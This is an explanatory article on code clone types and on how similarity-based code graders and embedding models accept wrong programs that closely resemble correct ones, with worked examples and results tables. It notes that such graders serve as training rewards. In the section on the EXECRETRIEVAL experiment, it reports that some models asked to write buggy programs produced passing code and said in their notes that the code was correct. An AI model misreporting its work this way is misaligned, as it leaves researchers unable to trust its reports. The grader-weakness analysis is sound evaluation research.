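# Can code graders that rely on similarity be fooled by programs that look alike but behave differently?

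## What are the four clone types, and what is a code grader?

Code clones are fragments of code that count as similar under some stated definition. Software engineers have studied them since at least the early 1990s, mostly to find code that programmers had copied from one place to another, and have built many tools that measure how similar two fragments are. Some automatic graders now use the same kind of comparison to score programs, including programs that language models write. These graders give a high score to a program that resembles one known to be correct.

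Copying is common. Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, cite studies that found 5% to 20% of the code in most systems was duplicated, and one that found about 50% in a COBOL system. Copying a fragment also copies its bugs, and whoever fixes a bug in one copy has to find all the others. Some teams still copy on purpose. In large financial systems, for instance, developers reuse tested code because changing shared code could break something that depends on it. Clone detection also helps to catch plagiarism and malicious software. Zakeri-Nasrabadi, Parsa and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic literature review on source code similarity measurement and clone detection*, reviewed 136 studies and found that plagiarism detection was the most common application after clone detection itself.

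For most of these purposes, resemblance is what matters. A plagiarised program with one broken line is still plagiarised, and an engineer hunting for copies of a bug wants to see every near match. But a grader has to judge whether a program works, and one broken line can make it fail.

### The four types

A clone pair is usually defined as two code fragments that are similar "according to some definition of similarity". *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) traces that wording to a joke the researcher Ira Baxter made at a workshop. To be more exact, researchers sort clones into four types. Their definitions vary in wording from paper to paper, but *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020) gives what is now the standard version.

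A short Java function from Dou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CC2Vec*, makes the types easy to compare. It computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both:

```java
private long gcd(long a, long b) {
  while (b != 0) {
    long t = a % b;
    a = b;
    b = t;
  }
  return a;
}
```

The expression `a % b` is the remainder of `a` divided by `b`. The loop keeps replacing `a` and `b` with `b` and the remainder until the remainder is 0. From 18 and 12 it goes to 12 and 6, then to 6 and 0, and returns 6.

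**Type-1** clones are identical apart from white space, layout and comments:

```java
private long gcd(long a, long b)
{ // Euclid's method
  while (b != 0) { long t = a % b; a = b; b = t; }
  return a;
}
```

**Type-2** clones may also differ in identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on) and in literal values, such as the 0 in the loop condition. Here `m` and `n` replace `a` and `b`:

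```java
private long gcd(long m, long n) {
  while (n != 0) {
    long t = m % n;
    m = n;
    n = t;
  }
  return m;
}
```

**Type-3** clones are similar code in which someone has added, removed or changed whole statements. This version stores `a` first and takes the remainder two lines later:

```java
public static int calculateGCD(int a, int b) {
  while (b != 0) {
    int t = a;
    a = b;
    b = t % b;
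  }
  return a;
}
```

**Type-4** clones, also called semantic clones, look different but do the same thing. Here the function calls itself and has no loop:

```java
public static int GCD(int a, int b) {
  // no remainder left, so the answer is a
  if (b == 0) return a;
  // otherwise repeat with b and the remainder
  return GCD(b, a % b);
}
```

Types 1 and 2 are clearly defined, but Types 3 and 4 are not. Researchers disagree about how many statements can change before two fragments no longer count as a Type-3 clone, and about how similarly two fragments must behave to count as a Type-4 clone. For example, Svajlenko and Roy leave open whether two sorting functions that use different algorithms qualify. Human judgement does not settle such cases reliably. In one experiment that Roy and Cordy describe, three experts failed to agree on more than 60% of the clones a tool had reported.

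### How detectors compare two fragments

The simplest detectors treat code as text. They strip out comments and extra spaces, then look for matching lines or for the longest sequence that both fragments share. This is fast and works for any programming language, but it is fragile. Moving a brace to a new line can defeat a line-by-line comparison, and renaming a variable changes every line that contains it.

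Token-based detectors cut code into tokens, the smallest meaningful units of a programming language, such as names, numbers, operators and brackets. Some of them replace every name with the same placeholder and search for identical sequences, so that a Type-2 clone becomes an exact match. The detector in *SourcererCC* (2015) treats a block of code as a bag of tokens, ignoring their order, and counts how many tokens two blocks share. Dou and colleagues calculate the score for the loop and the recursive function above, a pair from BigCloneBench, a large collection of labelled Java methods. The score is the number of shared tokens divided by the token count of the longer function. The two functions share 19 tokens and the longer has 38, so they score 0.5. The tool by default reports only pairs that score at least 0.7, so it misses this one. The renamed Type-2 version scores 29/38, or about 0.76,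 by the same formula, so the tool reports it.

Tree-based detectors parse the code as a compiler would and build an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program nest inside each other. In the function above, the `while` loop becomes a branch with its condition and three statements beneath it. The detector searches for subtrees that match or nearly match. Most such tools ignore the leaves of the tree, which hold the names and values, so renaming and layout don't affect the result. Tree-based detectors need a separate parser for each language, and they compare code more slowly.

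Graph-based detectors compare how a program's statements depend on one another. They build a program dependence graph, in which each statement is a node. An edge links two statements when one uses a value the other computed, or when one controls whether the other runs. Roy and Cordy (2008), in *Scenario-Based Comparison of Clone Detection Techniques*, give the example of a loop that updates a running sum and a running product on two adjacent lines. Swapping the two lines changes the text but not the graph. They estimated, from published descriptions and without running the tools, that only graph-based methods were likely to handle such reordering well. Matching parts of large graphs is very slow, and many tools therefore use approximations.

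Trained detectors learn the comparison from examples. A neural network turns each fragment into a code embedding, a list of numbers, in such a way that closeness between two lists stands for similarity between two fragments. The network in *CC2Vec* sorts the tokens of a function into 15 categories and combines them into one list. Its training is contrastive: it adjusts the network so that the embeddings of known clones move together and those of other pairs move apart. To compare two embeddings *u* and *v*, the detector computes their cosine similarity:

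cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which are then divided by the lengths of the lists as arrows in space. Lists that point the same way, such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), score 1, and lists at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), score 0. Other trained detectors pass both fragments to a classifier that outputs "clone" or "not a clone". In both kinds of detector, the training pairs determine what counts as close. A cosine near 1 means that two fragments are alike in whatever respects helped the network to tell those pairs apart, which may or may not include behaviour.

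A few detectors run both fragments on the same inputs and compare the results. Zakeri-Nasrabadi and colleagues list this method among the least used. It takes a lot of computation, and it cannot handle a fragment that does not run on its own, such as one from the middle of a function.

### Thresholds, precision and recall

A similarity score does not say by itself whether two fragments are clones. Somebody has to pick a decision threshold, the score at which the tool starts to answer yes. Two measures describe how well the resulting answers hold up. Precision is the share of reported pairs that really are clones, and recall is the share of real clones that the tool reports. With *D* for the set of reported pairs and *T* for the set of true ones:

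precision = |*D* ∩ *T*| / |*D*|

recall = |*D* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|

A tool that reports 50 pairs, 40 of them correct, when the code contains 100 true pairs has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. How much precision falls depends on the code. *Multi-threshold token-based code clone detection* (2020) ran two token-based tools at every whole-number threshold from 50% to 80% and, for each threshold, looked for the fragment length at which precision fell to 90%. A different precision floor would have produced a different set of "clones" from the same scores.

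Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires knowing all the true clones. Svajlenko and Roy mention a small program of 51,000 lines whose 1,244 functions form close to a million pairs to check by hand.

### Why no method is perfect

No tool can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave identically. This follows from Rice's theorem, proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953). By this theorem, if a property concerns only what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no general method can decide for every program whether it has that property. "Behaves exactly like this reference solution" is such a property. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul apply this result to Type-4 clones, concluding that where the definition demands identical function, no general method can decide whether a pair meets it.

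Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any two programs behave the same. Take any program *A* and any input *x*, and write a new program that first runs *A* on *x*, discards the result, and then computes the greatest common divisor of its own two inputs. If *A* eventually stops on *x*, the new program behaves exactly like `gcd`. If *A* runs forever, the new program never returns anything. Comparing the new program with `gcd` would therefore reveal whether *A* stops on *x*. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every *A* and *x*, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

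Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a given program is correct, and Rice himself noted that special methods exist for particular functions. The theorem also assumes a machine with unlimited memory. A real `gcd` on 64-bit numbers has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle one could try them all, but there are more than 10^38 pairs. In practice, any detector or grader that must return a verdict on every program is an approximation, and it matters a good deal which programs it gets wrong.

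### Code graders

A code grader is any automatic procedure that scores or accepts a program. Researchers use graders to compare models on benchmarks and to train them by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on such training for software and identifies three main sources of reward: checks by tools such as compilers and tests, comparison with a reference, and learned evaluators. Looking at the information each grader receives helps show what might fool it.

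A similarity score compares the candidate program with a reference solution that is known or assumed to be correct. It may count shared tokens, compare syntax trees or take the cosine between the two programs' embeddings. It does not use the task description or run either program. This is the same as clone detection between the candidate and the reference.

A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to judge whether a program is correct, or which of two programs is better. It receives the task, the candidate, and sometimes a reference solution. It can work through what the code would do, but it has to judge from the text alone unless it is given a way to run programs.

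A reward model also takes the task and the candidate, and it produces a score used to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. People train it to do this, typically on examples of better and worse answers. As with a trained clone detector, what the score measures depends on the examples.

A test suite runs the candidate on chosen inputs and checks the results against the expected ones, so the wording of the code doesn't affect the verdict. Masud and colleagues recommend rewards based on execution wherever a program can run and tests are available, but those conditions often aren't met. An editor's suggestion for the next few lines may not run on its own, and testing every proposed change to a large project takes a lot of resources, so similarity and learned scores remain in use.

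A grader can accept a wrong program, which is a false acceptance, or reject a right one, which is a false rejection. Test suites can make both errors. If the only tests for `gcd` are the pairs 4 and 8, and 5 and 10, a program that returns the smaller number passes. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul note that OpenAI stopped evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, partly because some of its tests rejected correct solutions.

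A wrong program can also get a high similarity score. Suppose a mistake changes the last statement of the original `gcd` from `return a` to `return b`. The loop ends only when `b` is 0, so the function now returns 0 whatever the inputs. Yet it shares 37 of its 38 tokens with the correct version and scores 0.97 on the overlap formula, while the correct recursive function scores 0.5. No threshold on that score can accept the recursive function and reject the broken one. Token overlap is a crude measure, and an embedding, a judge or a reward model might do better, but each must still be checked for whether its score depends on what the code does or how it looks.

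## Where do programs that look alike but behave differently fall among the clone types?

The broken `gcd`, which returns `b` instead of `a`, is a Type-2 clone of the correct one because the two differ in a single identifier. The standard scheme defines Types 1 to 3 by how the code looks and only Type-4 by what it does. It has no separate type for wrong look-alikes, which closely resemble a correct program but behave differently, so they usually count as Type-2 or Type-3 clones.

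Even the standard examples of these types change what the code does. In their 2007 survey, Roy and Cordy illustrate Type-2 with a fragment that renames the variables and changes `d = d + 1` to `x = x + 5`. They also allow inconsistent renaming. One of their fragments checks whether `a > b`, then adds 1 to `b` and sets `a` to 1. Its Type-2 clone checks whether `i > j`, then adds 1 to `i` and sets `j` to 1, so the variables' roles are swapped. Starting from 5 and 3, the first fragment ends with 1 and 4, and the second with 6 and 1. A stricter category, the parameterised clone, requires each name to change in the same way throughout, which would rule out both this pair and the broken `gcd`.

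One of their Type-3 examples comes from the Java standard library. The methods `getSoLinger` and `getSoTimeout` each look up one setting of a network connection and return it as a number. They differ in the method name, the setting name, the value they return if the lookup finds no number, and one extra keyword. Both methods are correct, but if the task were to return the timeout, `getSoLinger` would be a wrong answer that looked almost exactly like the right one.

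A detector that reports any of these pairs is correct by its own definition of a clone, but it is a mistake to take "clone" to mean that the two programs do the same thing. High precision doesn't rule out this mistake, because these pairs count as correct reports. In principle, a detector could report only such pairs and still have a precision of 1.

Automated checks of reported clones can also accept pairs that behave differently. *Towards Automating Precision Studies of Clone Detectors* (Saini, Farmahinifarahani and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that confirms some reported pairs of Java methods without a human judge. It accepts a pair as Type-2 if both methods make the same calls and use the same fields in the same order, and agree on 24 measurements, such as the number of loops, operators and numeric literals. The tool counts the literals but does not compare their values. A method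 that starts a running total at 1 instead of 0 will therefore usually pass as a Type-2 clone of the correct one, which is the right classification because the definition allows literal values to differ.

### The 1993 and 2009 definitions

The numbered types go back to a project on telephone-exchange software that the telecommunications firm BNR Europe and the University of Hertfordshire began in 1992. Carter, Frank and Tansley (1994), in *Clone detection in telecommunications software systems*, describe cloning as copying blocks of code and adapting them, sometimes "to implement new functionality". Their original definition of a Type-3 clone, which Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul quote from a 1993 paper, is very similar code that a programmer has changed slightly "to tailor it to some new function". On that wording, one would expect a Type-3 clone to behave differently from the original.

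*The Development of a Software Clone Detector*, by Davey, Barson and colleagues, calls a Type-3 clone "functionally identical" but, in the same sentence, keeps the project's earlier phrase about a new function. Taken literally, the two descriptions contradict each other. Their tool worked the same way under either description. It turned each procedure into 296 numbers, of which 100 described the indentation, 100 the line lengths and 96 how often each keyword appeared. It largely ignored names and operators, so changing a plus to a minus would not change any of the numbers.

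*Comparison and evaluation of code clone detection techniques and tools* (Roy, Cordy and Koschke, 2009) gives the definitions that later papers often cite. It defines a Type-3 clone as a copied fragment with changed, added or removed statements, on top of any Type-2 differences. This definition no longer mentions a new function, but it doesn't require the copy to keep the old one either, so a copy with such edits is a Type-3 clone whether it still works or the edits have broken it.

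The definition of Type-4 changed as well. In 1993 it meant a functionally identical clone, whatever it looked like, possibly written by someone who didn't know that the function already existed. The 2009 definition requires the same computation through "different syntactic variants", so the code now has to look different too. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul object that nobody has specified how different the syntax must be, which blurs the border with Type-3. BigCloneBench deals with this by dividing the uncertain range into bands of similarity.

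### Appearance against behaviour

Two separate questions are involved here: whether two programs look alike, and whether they do the same thing. Crossing them gives four cells.

| | Same behaviour | Different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks alike** | Correct close copy: Type-1, Type-2 or Type-3 | Wrong look-alike: also Type-1, Type-2 or Type-3 |
| **Looks different** | Correct program written another way: Type-4 | Unrelated program: not a clone |

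If one of the two programs is a reference solution, a grader that relies on similarity will tend to accept programs in the top row and reject those in the bottom row. It will therefore tend to wrongly accept programs in the top right cell and wrongly reject those in the bottom left.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, use the same four cells but number them differently. Their Type I is the correct close copy, their Type II is the correct program written another way (the standard Type-4, or semantic, clone), and their Type III is the unrelated program. Their Type IV is the wrong look-alike, which has the same syntax but a different function. This is the reverse of a standard Type-4 clone, so their "Type IV" results should not be read as results on semantic clones.

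Li and colleagues had language models write variants of existing programs, then sorted the variants by behaviour and appearance. A variant that passed the original's tests counted as behaving the same way. To measure appearance, they used CodeBLEU, a formula that combines shared token sequences with matches in the syntax tree and data flow. A cut-off of 0.4 agreed best with the labels of two people who had judged whether 100 variants were structurally similar to the originals. For programs from a second dataset, the researchers raised the cut-off to 0.5. Their printed example of a wrong look-alike scores about 0.45, so it would count as looking like the original under the first cut-off but not the second. The table's division by appearance therefore depends on a chosen cut-off, unlike its division by behaviour.

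### One function, five variants

This Python function adds up a list of numbers:

```python
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        s += x
    return s
```

It has 19 tokens, leaving out line breaks and indentation. Python's standard library includes a module called `difflib`, which scores the resemblance of two sequences as

ratio = 2*M* / *T*

where *M* is the number of matching tokens, taken in order, and *T* is the number of tokens in both programs together. Identical programs score 1.

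Changing the starting 0 to 1 gives a Type-2 clone that returns a total 1 too high for every list of whole numbers. Changing `+=` to `-=` gives a Type-3 clone that returns the total with its sign reversed, which is wrong unless the total is 0. Both clones keep 18 of the 19 tokens, so each scores 36/38, or about 0.95.

Python already has a function that adds up a list, so a correct answer can be much shorter:

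```python
def total(xs):
    return sum(xs)
```

This version has 11 tokens. Seven of them match the loop in order, six from the first line and one from the rest, so the ratio is 14/30, or about 0.47. Any pass mark between 0.47 and 0.95, such as 0.7, accepts the version that subtracts and rejects this one. A lower pass mark accepts both, and a higher one rejects both.

Renaming variables makes the problem worse. If `xs`, `s` and `x` become `values`, `acc` and `v`, the program still works, but only 12 tokens match and the score drops to 0.63. Detectors that replace names with placeholders avoid this penalty. CCFinder, one such detector that Roy and Cordy describe, also replaces constants. The last column of the table gives the ratio after both names and constants are replaced.

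| Change to the loop | Behaviour | Clone type | Score | Score with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return s` moved inside the loop | wrong for most lists | Type-1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `s = 0` becomes `s = 1` | always wrong | Type-2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| `s += x` becomes `s -= x` | wrong unless the total is 0 | Type-3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| variables renamed | right | Type-2 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| loop replaced by `sum(xs)` | right | Type-4 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

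The placeholders keep renaming from lowering a program's score, but they also hide the wrong starting value, so the program with that error now gets a perfect score. *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste*, by Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel, warns that replacing tokens can make code that behaves differently look equivalent to a detector.

The first row applies only to languages like Python, in which indentation affects what a program does. Indenting the last line by four more spaces puts it inside the loop, so the function returns after the first number. The two programs differ only in white space, so they are Type-1 clones under a literal reading of the definition. Saini and colleagues detect Type-1 clones by deleting comments and white space and checking whether the remaining text is identical. They note that this is safe for Java but that a language like Python would need more care.

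The problem remains when the one-line version replaces the loop as the reference. The wrong program `return max(xs)`, which finds the largest number, then matches 10 of 11 tokens and scores 0.91, while the correct loop scores 0.47. Longer programs don't help either. When one token out of *n* changes, the ratio is (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the same error that lowers the score by 0.05 in the loop would lower it by 0.01 in a program of 100 tokens.

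### Correct programs that look different

The `sum` version would matter little if people who solved the same problem usually wrote similar code. Juergens and colleagues tested this in 2010 by asking about 400 computer science undergraduates, working in small teams, to write a Java function from a single specification. The function had to split a string of email addresses and sort the addresses into valid and invalid ones. Of the 156 programs submitted, 109 compiled and passed the tests, and these ranged from 8 to 55 statements.

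The researchers ran two detectors on pairs of these programs: ConQAT, which compares tokens, and DECKARD, which compares syntax trees. They chose very loose settings. For example, ConQAT could report matches as short as five statements, although the usual minimum is 10 to 15. Even so, it matched at least 90% of the statements in only 0.1% of the pairs. DECKARD, which could process just 50 of the programs, did so in 0.8%. A grader that used one of the 109 programs as the reference solution and required a full match in ConQAT would have rejected nearly all the others.

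Improving these tools would not have helped much. Juergens and colleagues compared 55 pairs of programs by hand, looking for differences that no known code-matching method could handle. Only 4 pairs, about 7%, had none. In the rest, the students had used different algorithms or data structures. For example, some split the string with a library call, while others wrote their own loop in one of several ways. The programs varied this much even though the students had the same tests, had to use the same function header and could ask tutors for help, which should have made their programs more alike.

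The 109 programs agree on the tests but may differ on other inputs. One of the two that the paper prints splits the string with a Java method that treats the separator as a search pattern, in which certain characters have special meanings. The student guarded against only one of those characters, the backslash. If the separator is a vertical bar, this program cuts the string into single characters, and the other program doesn't. Juergens and colleagues were looking for duplicated work, and they even consider definitions of similar behaviour that would allow off-by-one errors, which a grader could not accept.

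A single student exercise is also a narrow base, so Wagner et al. (2016), in *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different?*, repeated the test on a larger scale. They took 100 accepted Java solutions and 100 accepted C solutions to each of 14 problems from the 2014 Google Code Jam, a programming contest. They counted two programs as fully similar if all but 16 lines matched, a generous threshold given that the average C program has 46 lines. Neither detector found a fully similar pair in Java. In C, ConQAT found 1.7% of pairs fully similar and DECKARD 0.01%. (The abstract reports none, but the paper's results include these few.) Partial matches were more common, though even ConQAT found them in only about 11.5% of pairs in either language. Both studies used only correct programs, so they measured false rejections but not false acceptances, and neither tried code embeddings.

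Wagner et al. also read a sample of 70 pairs of programs, all of which the contest had accepted, to see how the programs differed. The algorithm differed in 86% of the pairs, the libraries in 79% and the data structures in 69%. Many Java programs also differed in how they read their input or in whether they used classes.

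## How often do clone detectors and code embeddings accept wrong look-alikes?

Measuring false acceptances requires wrong programs that closely resemble right ones. Li and colleagues argue that existing collections contain few of these, so they generated their own. A year later, a second team also generated such programs, using a different method. Code embeddings did badly in both experiments, but part of the failure in the first came from the choice of threshold, and the scores in the second need to be compared with random guessing.

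### Rewritten programs

Li and colleagues picked one solution to each of the 104 programming exercises in POJ-104, which has 500 solutions per exercise, and had ChatGPT write test cases for it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then rewrote each solution in four ways, one for each combination of same or different appearance and behaviour. For the wrong look-alikes, the prompt asked for code that "appears similar in structure but performs absolutely different core functionality". A rewrite counted as wrong if it ran on the test inputs and gave different outputs. Two reviewers also checked a random fifth of the accepted programs by hand.

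These look-alikes are programs written in the same style for some other purpose, much as `getSoLinger` resembles `getSoTimeout`, not failed attempts at the exercise. A grader would presumably reject them more easily than it would reject a program with a single wrong operator.

The main test used BGE-M3, a general-purpose text embedding model with 560 million parameters. It embedded each rewrite and its source program, and the pair counted as "same function" if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was 0.6 or more. The researchers tested the model as published, after training on POJ-104, and after training on a separate portion of their new rewrites.

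| Rewrites in the test set | As published | Trained on POJ-104 | Trained on the rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, looks alike (538) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right, looks different (533) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, looks different (548) | 0.038 | 0.296 | 0.845 |
| Wrong look-alike (813) | 0.0025 | 0.149 | 0.743 |

Li and colleagues label these figures F1 scores. F1 normally combines precision and recall into one number:

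F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That formula doesn't work for the last two rows because they contain no true clones, so calculating recall would mean dividing by zero. The printed figures match the share of pairs that the model judged correctly. Of the 813 wrong look-alikes, the published model judged 2 correctly, compared with 121 after training on POJ-104 and 604 after training on the rewrites. So a score of 0.0025 in the last row means that BGE-M3 accepted 99.75% of the wrong look-alikes.

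The model accepted nearly every pair, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that resemblance misled it. It also accepted 527 of the 548 wrong programs that looked different, which a grader relying on resemblance should have rejected. It was right on 45% of all 2,432 pairs, compared with the 44% it would have scored by accepting every pair.

The threshold probably explains much of this. The 0.6 threshold had worked best for BGE-M3 on BigCloneBench, but it may not suit other models or collections. Even on BigCloneBench, the best threshold ranged from 0.3 for one model to 0.8 for two others. A stricter threshold on the new programs would have rejected more of the wrong ones, but perhaps some right ones too.

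The effect of resemblance is clearer after training, when the model rejected enough programs for the last two rows to differ. After training on POJ-104, it accepted 85% of the wrong look-alikes and 70% of the wrong programs that looked different. After training on the rewrites, it accepted 26% and 16%. Resemblance therefore made wrong programs harder to reject, by about 15 points after the first training and 10 after the second. A second model, bge-en-icl, showed the same pattern. It accepted 97% of the wrong look-alikes and 83% of the other wrong programs before training, and 44% and 31% after training on the rewrites.

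The pattern disappeared when Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks often used to test code-writing models. Before training, bge-en-icl correctly rejected 47 of 120 wrong look-alikes (a score of 0.39) and 49 of 120 wrong programs that looked different (0.41), a difference too small to show that resemblance mattered. After training, the scores were 0.975 and 0.895, so the look-alikes were now easier to reject.

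Training on hard negatives clearly helped on these tests, but it is unclear how well this carries over to other wrong programs. The same prompts produced the look-alikes for training and testing, so the models may partly have learned to recognise how GPT writes a look-alike. The gain was much smaller on xCodeEval, a separate code-search task with ordinary programs, where adding the rewrites to the training data raised accuracy from 42.3% to 43.4%.

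### One edit away from correct

*EXECRETRIEVAL* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) avoided the threshold problem by ranking programs against each other. It tested code search, in which someone describes a function in words and the system looks for a program that fits. The system embeds the description and every program in the pool, ranks the programs by their cosine similarity to the description, and is judged only on which program comes first.

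They used two language models to build the pool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,000 task descriptions, of which 954 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a correct Python program, a set of 7 to 10 tests, and four mutants of the program. The prompt allowed six kinds of edit:

- using a wrong operator
- using a wrong comparison
- swapping two arguments
- removing the check for a special case
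- making a value off by one
- making a boundary off by one

For example, one task is to return the smallest power of two that is at least *n*. The correct program first returns 1 if `n < 2`. One mutant changes the check to `n <= 2`, so it is wrong only when *n* is 2. Another ends with `return n - 1` instead of `return n + 1`.

Kapoor and Khan then ran every program. In the final set of 939 tasks, each correct program passes all its tests and each of the 3,755 mutants fails at least one. This check was necessary because in earlier attempts, when two Claude Sonnet models had more freedom in how to write the wrong programs, 127 of their 400 "wrong" programs passed the tests. In 40 of those cases, the model had written in its note on the bug that the code was correct.

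The researchers tested 23 embedding configurations. The best, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, ranked a passing program first for only 33.1% of tasks. It usually found the right group of programs, ranking a passing program in the top five for 99.7% of tasks and in the top ten for all of them. When it ranked a failing program first, that program was one of the task's own mutants 99.4% of the time.

To see how much the mutants mattered, Kapoor and Khan removed some or all of each task's mutants from the pool and recalculated the results. The table gives the share of tasks for which a passing program ranked first. Its last row gives the share expected if the system always found the right group but ranked the programs in it at random.

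| Mutants left per task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 99.3% | 67.8% | 50.7% | 40.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 98.4% | 71.8% | 54.1% | 41.8% | 32.9% |
| Mistral Embed | 92.8% | 61.5% | 42.5% | 30.4% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.6% | 61.3% | 40.9% | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| Random order within the group | 100% | 50% | 33.3% | 25% | 20% |

Gemini Embedding 2 beat chance by 18 points when choosing between a correct program and one mutant, and by 13 points with all the mutants included. It therefore detects some of the difference between right and wrong programs, but even with a single mutant it was wrong about one time in three.

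Most of the other models did worse than chance with all the mutants present. Only 5 of the 23 configurations scored above 20%, and 13 scored below 10%, including BGE-M3 at 8.5%. Overall, the embeddings still favored the correct program over an individual mutant slightly more often than not. Across all 23 configurations, a mutant scored at least as high as the correct program in 44.3% of comparisons, compared with about 50% for an embedding that could not tell them apart.

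The two results are compatible if each edit moves a program's score up or down more or less at random. To come first, the correct program has to beat all four mutants. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, that would happen

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%

of the time. With a 55.7% chance of winning each comparison, the figure is 0.557⁴, or about 10%. So the correct program often ends up in the middle of its group, with some mutants above it and some below. Some of the weaker models also missed for a more ordinary reason. Even with no mutants in the pool, the weakest put the right program first for only 53% of tasks.

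The paper also reports that the correct program scored below at least one of its mutants in 66.8% of tasks with Gemini Embedding 2 and 78.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Random ordering would give 80%.

The kind of bug made little difference. Mutants with a wrong comparison beat or tied with the correct program most often (48.0%), and mutants missing a special-case check did so least often (39.3%). The rates for the other four kinds were between 42.8% and 47.0%.

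Larger edits did not help much either. Half of the mutants differ from the correct program by a single character, and the rate for these was 43.4%, compared with 47.5% for edits of 6 to 20 characters and 39.5% for longer ones. Kapoor and Khan also combined several bugs in one program and tested four of the embedding models on 371 tasks. Programs with one bug were at least as close to the description as the correct version in 49.0% of comparisons, and programs with four bugs were in 47.6%.

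### From code search to grading

These results apply to grading only indirectly, because the experiment compared programs with a description in words rather than with a reference solution. A description gives neither a correct program nor its mutants an advantage, but a mutant may score higher than a correct program when both are compared with a reference solution, as happened with the variants of `total`.

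The experiment also covered only short, self-contained Python functions with artificial bugs, and every task had near-identical wrong versions in the pool. Kapoor and Khan note that nobody has measured how often this happens in practice, but they think it is plausible when a coding agent stores its failed attempts or a search includes file versions from before a bug was fixed.

*Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) provides some evidence from real bugs by comparing functions that contained a security flaw with the same functions after a programmer patched them. The cosine similarity between the two versions was typically 0.97 to 0.99, and it averaged 0.9988 for CodeBERT, an early embedding model for code. A grader that used the patched function as its reference would accept the flawed one at any threshold mentioned so far.

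A high cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, though, because some models give high scores to almost any two pieces of code. When Li and colleagues ran the published version of CodeBERT on BigCloneBench with a threshold of 0.5, it found 98% of the true clones, but only 13% of the pairs it accepted were clones. Accepting every pair would have given about the same precision. So a CodeBERT score of 0.9988 means little unless we know how the model scores unrelated functions.

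### Trained clone detectors

The embeddings so far were mostly general-purpose models. Detectors built to recognise clones might do better, but some tests that seem to measure their false acceptance do not actually measure it. Pinku, Mondal and Roy (2024) ran two such tests on five trained detectors in *On the Use of Deep Learning Models for Semantic Clone Detection*.

One study trained CodeBERT on GPTCloneBench, a collection of clones that a GPT model wrote, and it reached an F1 score of 0.99. The collection's positive examples are semantic clones, and its negative examples are Type-1 to Type-3 clones. But the negative examples may behave exactly like the originals, so a model can score well by rejecting any two programs that look alike, regardless of what they do.

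For the other test, Pinku and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same programming question and applied 15 standard edits to the code, such as deleting a line or changing a number. They still labelled the edited pairs as clones, although they acknowledge that an edit may change what the code does. They counted a detector as robust if its score stayed about the same. C4, which is designed to detect clones across programming languages, was the most robust. Its F1 score was 0.66 on the original pairs and remained 0.66 after a line was deleted. They infer from such results that the edits did not change the code's behaviour much, but a detector that failed to detect broken programs would produce the same figures.

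*Dataset of Functionally Equivalent Java Methods* (Higo, 2024) provides a more direct test on code from real projects. It began with about 314 million lines of open-source Java. The tool EvoSuite generated tests from individual methods by recording what each method returned. Two methods became a candidate pair if they had the same input and output types and passed each other's tests. Three master's students then read 2,194 of these pairs and judged 1,342 to be equivalent and 852 not.

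The differences between the inequivalent methods can be small. In one pair, both methods check whether two tables of values are equal, but one returns false for empty tables and the other returns true. EvoSuite had generated 17 tests for the two methods, and none caught this difference. The methods in all 852 inequivalent pairs had passed each other's tests, so a grader that relied on those tests would have accepted every pair.

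Higo ran three detectors on the pairs. NIL compares sequences of tokens. InferCode embeds syntax trees and compares the embeddings by cosine similarity. ASTNN is a neural network that reads a syntax tree statement by statement and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It had performed almost perfectly on older datasets. For InferCode and ASTNN, the table uses the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on these same pairs.

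| Detector | Equivalent pairs accepted | Inequivalent pairs accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIL | 34.5% | 27.5% | 49.3% |
| InferCode | 83.8% | 67.1% | 64.0% |
| ASTNN | 94.2% | 90.4% | 61.3% |
| Accepting every pair | 100% | 100% | 61.2% |

ASTNN did barely better than a rule that accepts every pair. InferCode was somewhat better at separating equivalent from inequivalent pairs, but it still accepted two thirds of the inequivalent ones. NIL wrongly accepted far fewer pairs, mainly because it rejected most pairs of both kinds.

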